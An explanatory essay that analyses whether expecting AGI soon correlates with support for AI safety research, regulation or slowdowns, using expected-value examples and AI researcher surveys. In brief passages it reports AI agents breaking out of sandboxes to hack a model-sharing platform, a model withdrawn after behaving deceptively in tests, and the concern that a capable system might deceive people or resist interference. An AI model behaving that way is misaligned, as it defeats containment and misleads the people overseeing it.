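# Do people who expect AGI soon support AI safety measures more?

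## What counts as a short timeline and as support for AI safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economic work at least as well as people. People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline, and usually give it as the year by which they see a 50% chance that AGI exists. Timelines range from a year or two to many decades. People debating AI policy often assume that those with short timelines will support AI safety more, whether that means more research into making AI safe, more rules for the companies that build it, or slower development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a report on American public opinion, argues for example that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for laws on AI.

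If support for safety depends on expecting AGI soon, it will rise and fall with forecasts, which change a great deal. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, the median date was 2033, although it had moved two years later over the previous year, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Its *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, then lengthened in the second half of the year. By July 2026 they had shortened again.

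At least one well-known commentator has changed his position on policy along with his forecast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recalls deciding not to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In 2026, with his timeline about a year shorter than it had been that January, he thought the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the downsides. Missed forecasts could also weaken support for safety measures. Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that when a widely publicised year passes without incident, the public may dismiss everyone who mentioned it, along with their concerns about risk.

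### How soon is "soon"?

A forecast that advanced AI is 15 years away counted as a short timeline in 2016 but counts as a long one now. In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, Helen Toner (2025) recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing at once. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come within 30 years and thought preparation was a waste of time. By 2026, as Ord notes, many defenders of long timelines were themselves saying 10 or 20 years.

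Most recent writers call a timeline short if it puts AGI within about ten years, but some are much stricter. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* uses 2027 for short, 2035 for medium and 2045 for long. Those dates are for the full automation of AI research and development, a narrower event than AGI.

Definitions of the event vary just as widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Large surveys of AI researchers ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) told 111 AI experts to think of systems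 better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Metaculus question includes robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that existing systems already qualify as AGI. Two people can therefore give dates decades apart only because they define AGI differently.

A single-year forecast also leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, had a median of 2030 in the forecast that Ord discusses, which was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals went wrong, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. If a survey records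 only medians, Kokotajlo's timeline will be classed as short and Ord's as long, although their distributions overlap heavily.

### Four separate beliefs

People tend to conflate four views about AI: when someone expects AGI to arrive, when they want it to be built, how powerful or beneficial they think AI will be, and how dangerous they think it will be. Anyone with views on AI is likely to hold several of these, but for each one, some people hold it without at least one of the others that usually accompany it.

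Sarma and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but added that it could take much longer. That is a fairly short timeline by all but the most recent standards. Yet LeCun puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The probability a person assigns to AI causing one is their risk estimate, or P(doom).

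The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants advanced AI fairly soon, though he doesn't claim to know when it will come or think it is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could raise this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom acknowledges that this result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Even so, it shows that a person can think the risk is high and still want AGI early. Survey answers about when people want AGI therefore can't be used as evidence of when they expect it.

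People can also believe that AI will be very powerful but expect this to be far off. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects AI to take over all remote work eventually, which would make it one of the most powerful technologies in history. According to Ord, his median date for this is 2045. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics", some of whom expect AGI-level systems soon but think that regulation, the cost of reorganising firms and the need for robots will delay any economic transformation until the 2040s or later. A powerful technology may also do more harm than good, and survey questions about AI's "potential" often leave unclear whether the word refers to power or benefit.

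Finally, a person can be sure of the danger without having a timeline. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but they decline to name a date in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They want action soon because nobody knows how much time is left.

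Survey questions can easily merge these beliefs. Field asked respondents whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". A person might disagree because they expect AGI within five years, or because they think a danger 40 years off deserves attention now. The answer combines a forecast with a judgement about what the forecast should imply, and no later analysis can separate the two. Field's other timeline question was about what respondents wanted. It offered four positions on when "we should" build AGI, from never to as fast as possible.

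### Three kinds of safety measure

Support for AI safety can mean support for any of three kinds of action. The first is funding more safety research, such as work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or on making them reliably do what their developers intend. The second is government rules on how companies build and use AI. The third is slowing development, with anything from a short pause to a permanent ban.

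Someone may well favour funding AI safety research but oppose rules and delays, which place a greater burden on people building AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, critics of early regulation worry that it imposes compliance burdens that large companies can bear but start-ups cannot, hinders open-source development, and deters research. To someone who expects great benefits from AI, a long pause is an even greater loss. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually under ten years, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He still cares about safety, since the only purpose of waiting in his models is to let safety research advance.

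Other people care most about rules. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take both present and long-term risks seriously in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but want policy to concentrate on accountability for AI rather than on AGI. A survey that measured support only by asking about research into AGI risk could easily class them as unconcerned. Yudkowsky and Soares, who see little hope of making superintelligence safe, want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, so someone with their views would not accept a bigger research budget as a substitute.

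Some of these measures should also depend on forecasts more than others. Sarma and colleagues argue that some investments make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including safety research at the leading companies, government expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Aggressive near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if timelines are short. If people reason this way, short timelines should correlate more strongly with support for urgent restrictions than with support for research. Forecasts can also change which research a person prefers. Forethought suggests that detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, while outreach to students is worthwhile if that takes until 2035 or later. A person whose timeline shortens may therefore switch to a different kind of safety work while supporting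 safety as much as before.

### How to read a correlation

Most studies of the link between AGI timelines and support for AI safety report a correlation coefficient, *r*, which describes how closely two sets of answers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Here are five invented people, with the year each expects AGI and their support for strict AI regulation on a scale from 1 to 5.

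| Person | Job | Expected arrival of AGI | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Safety researcher | 2030 | 3 |
| Omar | Safety researcher | 2035 | 5 |
| Ines | Safety researcher | 2040 | 4 |
| Paul | Software engineer | 2045 | 1 |
| Greta | Software engineer | 2050 | 2 |

The average year is 2040 and the average support is 3. To find *r*, we first multiply each person's distance from the average year by their distance from the average support. Omar's year is 5 years before the average and his support is 2 points above average, so his product is −10. The five products add up to −30. The squared distances add up to 250 for the years and 10 for support. We multiply these two totals and take the square root, which gives 50. Dividing −30 by 50 gives an *r* of −0.6.

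The sign is negative because a larger number means a *later* date, so people with earlier dates tend to be more supportive. If the question had been "How likely is AGI by 2035?", the same opinions would produce a positive *r*. Field coded the question about desired timelines so that higher values meant wanting AGI sooner, and found that people who wanted it sooner tended to think catastrophic risks overstated. A reader who took "timeline" to mean the expected year would misread this as evidence that people who expect AGI *later* worry less, which would favour the popular assumption.

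Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. In the table, that share is 36% of the variation in support. An *r* of −0.2 would account for only 4%. In a large survey, a correlation that weak can be statistically significant even though people with the same timeline differ in their support almost as much as respondents overall.

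Across all five people in the table, earlier forecasts go with more support, but this pattern comes entirely from the gap between the two jobs. On average, the safety researchers expect AGI in 2035 and score 4 for support, while the engineers expect it in mid-2047 and score 1.5. Within each job, people with later forecasts tend to be more supportive. The correlation among the three researchers is +0.5, and of the two engineers, Greta has both the later date and the higher score. Real data need not look like this, but comparing group averages cannot rule it out.

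Short timelines have a causal effect on support if changing a person's forecast, and nothing else, would change their support. Even a strong correlation between individuals doesn't establish this. People who already worry about AI may read more about it and pick up short timelines from what they read. Or a third factor, such as working among people who often talk about AGI, may produce both the short timeline and the support. Wiblin's change of mind comes closer to showing a causal effect, because it follows one person over time and he cites shorter timelines himself. But by then leading AI companies had also said they wanted the capacity for a coordinated pause, and he cites that too. The clearest test is a survey experiment in which researchers give randomly chosen respondents evidence that AGI will come sooner, then compare their support with that of the other respondents.

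### From forecast to support

In the usual account of the link, expecting AGI soon raises a person's estimate of the danger, and the higher estimate makes them want safety measures. LeCun is an exception to the first step, since he has a fairly short forecast but almost no fear of catastrophe, and Bostrom is an exception to the second. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the danger without relying on a forecast. People who expect AGI soon may also support safety measures for reasons other than catastrophe, such as wanting rules to protect jobs.

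Values and circumstances also affect the last step. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but make different decisions because they weigh security against innovation differently. They also report that in 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This is suggestive evidence that forecasts matter to policy choices, but it concerns which measures people recommended, and someone can change their recommendation without caring any more or less about safety.

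The year people expect AGI can be only weakly correlated with their support for safety measures, even if both are moderately correlated with their estimate of the risk. Suppose the correlation between expected year and risk estimate is −0.3, and the correlation between risk estimate and support is 0.4. If forecasts affect support only through the risk estimate, and both relationships are linear, the correlation between expected year and support is the product of the two, −0.12. That accounts for less than 1.5% of the variation in support. A survey would need about 540 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation at the usual 5% significance level. A survey with 111 respondents, the size of Field's, would fail to detect it about three times in four.

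## Why expecting AGI soon might raise support for safety, and who disagrees

The usual argument from a short timeline to safety measures has four premises:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. AGI could cause a catastrophe.
3. Acting now would make that catastrophe less likely.
4. The action is worth what it costs.

A timeline is only a prediction of when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2029 may not support safety measures, because they think AGI will be harmless, that it is too close for any law to matter, or that it is so valuable that delaying it would be a tragedy. Some well-known people who doubt that AGI is near still want strict rules.

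### The argument as a calculation

Together, the four premises give an expected value, which counts each outcome in proportion to its probability:

> Value of a measure = P(AGI in the period) × P(catastrophe given AGI) × share of the risk averted × loss − cost

P stands for probability. Suppose three people are considering a safety measure for the next ten years, and each thinks it would reduce the risk by a tenth.

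| Person | P(AGI within ten years) | P(catastrophe given AGI) | Share of risk averted | Value before cost, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| C | 50% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.025% |

A and B differ only in their forecasts, and A has five times as much reason to act, as the popular assumption implies. But B, who thinks AGI is unlikely within ten years, has four times as much reason to act as C, who thinks it is as likely as not. If C became certain that AGI would arrive within ten years, C's value would only double to 0.05%, which is half of B's.

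People's estimates of the risk from AI can also differ far more than their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a decade differs by only a factor of ten from someone who is certain it will. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and Coursera, told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI wiping out humanity over the next century was about 1 in 10 million (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, 2023). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade in a September 2026 post, which appears in Marcus's *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). The two estimates differ by a factor of about a million. Hubinger's is not unusual among people who worry about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher from leading researchers.

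Whether the three people in the table disagree about a measure depends on its price. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, about 8 billion people, the measure would save an expected 40 million lives on A's estimate, 8 million on B's and 2 million on C's. If the measure is a research programme costing $1 billion, C would be paying $500 per life, so all three should support it. On Ng's estimate, a $1 billion programme that averted a tenth of the risk would save an expected 80 lives, at $12.5 million each. Anyone who opposes even cheap research must therefore think the danger is far lower than C does, or doubt that the research would achieve anything. A and B are more likely to disagree with C about expensive measures, such as a long halt to development.

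### People who want action even if AGI is far off

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, argues for preparing for AGI whether or not it is close. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for the same series of Senate forums, describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant dimension. Russell thought large language models were probably part of what AGI requires, but that nobody yet knew what else was needed. Every AI researcher he had spoken to that year thought AGI was much closer than they had previously believed. His case for preparing, however, was that humanity may reach "a dead end" if it prepares too late, whereas preparing too early would leave society with time to spare.

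Preparation also takes time. If learning to control AGI takes 20 years, work should start now unless AGI is very unlikely within that time. Few people can say AGI is that unlikely today, since many defenders of long timelines now expect it in 10 or 20 years.

Russell wants developers to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must. At a minimum, he would require proof that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He expects such rules to push companies to do more safety research.

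Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models alone won't lead to AGI, yet he wants both a pause and regulation. He writes that current and near-future machines are too unreliable to trust, while people keep giving them more power over the world. He describes his P(doom) as low and his "p(dystopia)" as high. He fears AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. None of these requires AGI, so the formula wouldn't need P(AGI) to capture his worries.

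Gary Marcus would stop companies from building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can rely on to follow instructions until they find a way to make it trustworthy, but he opposes a permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) criticises a bill in the US Congress as too broad, certain to leave the United States behind, and too focused on hypothetical future risks. He would accept a temporary pause, possibly lasting years, and wants a government agency for AI. In October 2026 he argued that companies' self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In a survey that asked only when people expect AGI and whether they support regulation, someone with his views would count against the popular assumption that people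 who expect AGI soon support safety measures more.

### People who think the danger is overstated

Some AI researchers tell surveys that AGI is too distant to worry about. Ng's objection is different: he sees no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction, whenever it arrives. To reach his figure of 1 in 10 million, Ng breaks one extinction scenario into three steps:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%).
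- Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it (less than 1%).
- It gains the ability to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons (less than 1%).

He multiplies the three figures and notes that at this rate AI would cause extinction about once in a billion years. He thinks others' estimates are higher because people tend to overestimate very small probabilities, especially when they can picture the disaster, so averaging experts' opinions will exaggerate the risk.

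Multiplying the figures works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the first system went rogue because of a flaw in training methods that all the leading companies use, rival systems might well have the same flaw, and 1% for the second step would be too low. With 10% at every step, the result is 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times higher. Ng calls his calculation hypothetical and accepts that some of its assumptions are debatable. It also covers only extinction, so it leaves out a disaster that killed a billion people, which Marcus might count as a catastrophe.

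Ng based his first figure partly on the claim that AI in 2023 was already good at avoiding accidental harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that year, OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it behaved deceptively in tests, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Both cases are evidence that AI can seriously misbehave, though neither involved a plan to kill anyone. Ng has not changed his mind, and in September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin's (2026) *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

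Ng also argues that many people have something to gain from spreading fear. In his Senate statement, he says large companies want rules that would keep out new competitors, charities want donations and individuals want attention. In a 2026 newsletter, *Seedance makes a splash*, he adds that AI companies benefit from stories that make their products sound powerful. These motives are a reason to check the warnings carefully, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong. Companies selling AI also have a motive to play down its dangers.

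Even so, Ng supports some safety measures. He compares AI to the electric motor, which can power a blender, a dangerous medical device or an armed drone. He argues that governments should regulate the device or the drone rather than motors above a certain horsepower. He therefore opposes rules that depend on how much computation a company uses to train a model. But he supports rules on AI in medicine, lending and self-driving cars, with stricter requirements for products that reach more people. He also wants more transparency from large platforms and more funding for government agencies to work out how AI might cause a catastrophe and how likely that is. So a person can believe that the chance of extinction is one in millions and still support research and regulation.

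Yann LeCun, already an exception to the usual account because of his fairly short forecast, told Forlini (2026) that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In his view, OpenAI's agents did exactly what people had asked, and the break-in happened because the company had badly designed the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. In Seoul later that month, he argued that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take control, because AI improves gradually across many fields. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean).

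LeCun and Russell both compare AI with aviation. LeCun takes the safety of jets as a reason not to slow AI down, while Russell points out that aircraft makers have to prove their designs safe first. They disagree over whether engineers will see serious problems early enough to fix them. If AI improves gradually and its failures start small, companies can learn from each one, as aircraft makers did. Russell worries that a sufficiently capable system might deceive people about its aims or stop them from interfering, and then trial and error would no longer work.

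Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He doesn't mind people discussing far-fetched ideas now and then, but he thinks it is very harmful to young people and to the development of technology when such ideas dominate the debate.

People who accept that the danger is high may still have less reason to act than the formula implies. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds that under a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. The formula treats the loss as fixed, but someone who expects a high risk in every future century should also expect humanity's future to be short. Suppose the risk is 10% per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last ten centuries, counting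 this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, gains 1% of ten centuries, or ten years. If the risk is instead 1% per century, humanity can expect to last 100 centuries if it survives this one, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1% of that, also ten years.

This objection doesn't apply for people who give moral weight only to those alive today. It is also much weaker for anyone who thinks, as many of those who warn about AGI do, that most of the danger will come when AGI arrives and will fall sharply afterwards.

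### Whether an earlier arrival is more dangerous

Many people who worry about AI think a catastrophe is more likely if AGI comes early, because researchers and governments will have had less time to prepare. Hubinger writes that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure it does what people intend. If finding a plan takes another 15 years, AGI in 2030 will be more dangerous than AGI in 2045.

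For someone who thinks AGI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner, a shorter timeline also raises the overall risk estimate. Suppose Dev is sure that AGI will come eventually, and puts the risk at 20% if it arrives within ten years and 10% if it arrives later. If he sees a 20% chance that it arrives within ten years, his overall risk estimate is 12%. If new evidence raises that chance to 60%, his estimate rises to 16%. If he had put the risk at 10% regardless of the date, the same evidence would have led him to expect the danger sooner, but his estimate would have stayed at 10%.

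Dev also has a reason to support a slowdown because, by his estimate, delaying AGI beyond the next ten years would halve the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is the same at any date would expect a delay only to postpone the danger.

However, extra time helps only if people use it well. If AGI comes later, more companies and countries might be able to build it, and some might be careless. Ng notes that AI could also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, so waiting would prolong those. Published risk estimates often don't show how much the risk depends on when AGI arrives. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the chance of unaligned AI causing an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%. That figure alone doesn't show how much more dangerous AGI would be in 2030 than in 2080.

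Recent statements by Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, fit the argument well. He had long believed that AI would improve fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Two months later, he gave superintelligence about a one-third chance of arriving within a year and thought it pretty likely that people would need to slow the process (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). However, the same events may have changed his forecast, his level of alarm and his view on slowing down all at once.

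### Whether there is time for a measure to work

A shorter timeline can make a safety measure less valuable. Suppose a research programme takes five years to produce results, which would then avert a tenth of the risk. Two people, D and E, are both sure that AGI will arrive within 20 years and put the risk at 10%. D thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in the first five years, while E thinks the chance is 20%. If AGI arrives before the results, the programme achieves nothing. Its value is therefore 20% × 10% × 10%, or 0.2% of the potential loss, for D and 0.8% for E, so E has four times as much reason to fund it despite having the longer timeline.

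Suppose governments could instead pass an emergency rule that took effect at once, expired after five years and, like the programme, averted a tenth of the risk while in force. The figures would then be reversed, at 0.8% for D and 0.2% for E. If a survey question about "support for AI safety" covered both measures, D and E could give the same answer even though D had good reason to prefer the rule and E the programme.

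In a 2014 essay, Ord gave reasons for doing such work early and reasons for waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help, so some work is better left until later. But some work has to be done in sequence, and adding more researchers at the end can't make up for a late start. He recommended that over the following decade, which has now passed, people put more effort into choosing a direction, improving their own skills and attracting others to the field. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody can pin down when transformative AI will arrive, and that people should take this into account when dividing up the work. Some could prepare for an early arrival and others for a late one.

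Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can prepare usefully for superintelligence today. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a technology like earlier ones, and in slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan says he expects its transformative effects to unfold "over decades". According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, their view implies that even if superintelligence does become a threat, measures designed for it now will prove to be aimed at the wrong problems.

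Instead, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or building society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever form it takes. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major policy goal. They argue that drastic interventions meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The share of risk averted in the formula would then be negative. According to the Jotwell review, they object to aggressive safety laws such as the California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, but their argument doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or job losses. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that resilience matters for these more diffuse risks too, and that they never meant the word "normal" to suggest that adapting to AI would be easy.

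Some people give up on legislation because they think AGI is too close. In November 2026, some in the AI safety community believed that recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors by itself, might begin as soon as the following summer. Hashim and colleagues report that some had given up hope of a policy solution. They quote the journalist Kelsey Piper describing people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had stopped working towards laws or treaties because these would take too long. Piper calls the only remaining option, persuading companies to slow down voluntarily, "a terrible plan".

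Hashim agrees with her that giving up would be a mistake. He thinks the US Congress can act quickly when it wants to, and that states may be even quicker. A report for California's governor had just proposed letting the state limit recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and Hashim thought such a law might pass early in 2027. Both sides had short timelines and wanted action, but they disagreed about how likely a law was to pass in time, which should be another factor in the formula. People who had given up might well still say in a survey that they supported regulation, so a question about support wouldn't show that they had stopped working for it.

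Safety research might also fail, or even backfire. In October 2026, Russell said that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible, according to The Information. If so, more alignment research would avert little of the risk, but requiring companies to prove their systems safe would still keep unsafe ones off the market. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes how better safety techniques might not reduce the danger. Actors who care mainly about their own survival can be expected to accept more risk to everyone's lives than would be best for humanity, and safer technology could encourage them to go ahead with a launch they would otherwise postpone.

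### Whether the measure is worth its cost

A research budget costs the same whether or not AGI arrives. The main downside of a slowdown is that people wait longer for AGI's benefits, which happens only if AGI was really on its way. Forecasts therefore matter less for deciding whether to support a slowdown than for deciding whether to fund research.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AGI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that a one-year pause just before it arrived would avert a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. If AGI is coming, 6 million more people would die because of the pause. A and B put the risk at 10%, so on their estimate the pause would save an expected 80 million lives. C puts the risk at 0.5%, so on C's estimate it would save only 4 million. A and B should therefore support the pause, and C should oppose it. B thinks AGI is much less likely than A does,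 but they should still agree about the pause because the probability of AGI multiplies both the lives saved and the lives lost.

Whether a pause seems worthwhile to someone depends heavily on what they expect AGI to achieve. In this example, the pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.75%. For someone who thinks AGI would prevent all 60 million deaths, the risk has to be above 7.5%. People with high hopes for AI can therefore oppose a slowdown even if they think the danger is considerable. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make a pause worthwhile at a much lower risk.

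Nick Bostrom reasons similarly, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares, he observes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). Yet in many versions of his model, it is best to advance quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. In an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

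Accelerationists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen want as few restrictions as possible. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, and in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. Bostrom thinks that the danger may be high and that the benefits may justify it, whereas Andreessen dismisses the danger and so sees no benefit in slowing down. SiliconANGLE (2023) describes Ng as agreeing with Andreessen in opposing regulation that holds back development, but Ng also wants rules on applications and more public money for studying the risks. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used in much of the AI boom, has also argued for speed. At a September 2026 conference where Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Huang advised "Run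 as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

A slowdown may also require intrusive enforcement. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 2026 discussion in which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced AI. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Such surveillance would affect society whether or not AGI was close, so people who think AGI is far away have more reason to object. Forecasts should therefore affect support for a heavily policed ban more than support for a short pause that companies agree among themselves.

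## What surveys of AI researchers show

In surveys, many AI researchers have said when they expect advanced AI and how much they worry about it. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect it sooner and their support for safety research grew, but these changes mostly happened at different times. In one survey, researchers who said AGI was too distant to worry about were somewhat more likely to think its dangers were exaggerated. That survey had no question about when respondents expected AGI, and the published results of the largest survey that did have one don't show how each person's date relates to their other answers.

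### Forecasts and support from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part in 2023, about 15% of those contacted. Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it. They also said how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now.

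| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | Want safety research prioritised more | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 49% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 68% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 70% | 5% |

Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points while the forecast date moved by one year. Over the next year, the date moved by 13 years and support rose by two points. The year by which researchers saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fits no better with the popular assumption that people who expect AGI soon support safety measures more. That year moved later, from 2025 to 2029, between 2016 and 2022, when support grew most.

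Only 167 people answered the question about safety research in 2016, and 263 in 2022, so these changes are uncertain. The 95% interval for the rise from 2016 to 2022 is about 10 to 28 points. For the change from 2022 to 2023, it runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. Support may have grown a little in 2023, but almost certainly by less than it had over the previous six years.

The wording of the question may hide some growth in support. Two widely publicised open letters on AI safety came out in 2023, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher who wanted society to do more about safety than they had in 2022, but who also thought it was already doing more, could have given the same answer both times. Three surveys are also too few to separate the effect of forecasts from everything else that changed.

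Risk estimates didn't rise with shorter forecasts either. Between 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, so their answers leave out the probability that it arrives at all. A shorter forecast should raise the answer only for someone who, like Dev in the earlier example, thinks AGI is more dangerous if it comes early. If many researchers think so, something else must have outweighed that effect in 2023. A change in who took part is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues that year, but people from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest.

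Wanting more safety research is also a mild form of support. The examples shown to respondents included research on existential risk, but also work on making AI's decisions easier to understand and on policies to spread its benefits, so someone worried mainly about deepfakes could easily have said "more". Respondents were also asked about 11 possible harms over the next 30 years, and 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other harm.

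Researchers were much more divided about slowing AI down. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% said faster progress would, and 27% chose the current speed. The question was new that year, so the answers can't show whether support for a slowdown had grown as forecasts shortened.

### What the same data could show about individuals

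Averages can stay the same even if the researchers with the shortest timelines are also the most worried. Grace and colleagues compare answers by region, sector, seniority and how much respondents had thought about the subject. They don't report whether respondents who gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence also gave higher risk estimates or wanted more safety research.

The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check for a correlation. In 2023, about 1,700 people gave usable dates for HLMI, and nearly all respondents gave a risk estimate. AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so roughly 800 people should have answered both the question about HLMI's date and the one about safety research. Either group is large enough to detect a correlation as weak as the −0.12 in the earlier example.

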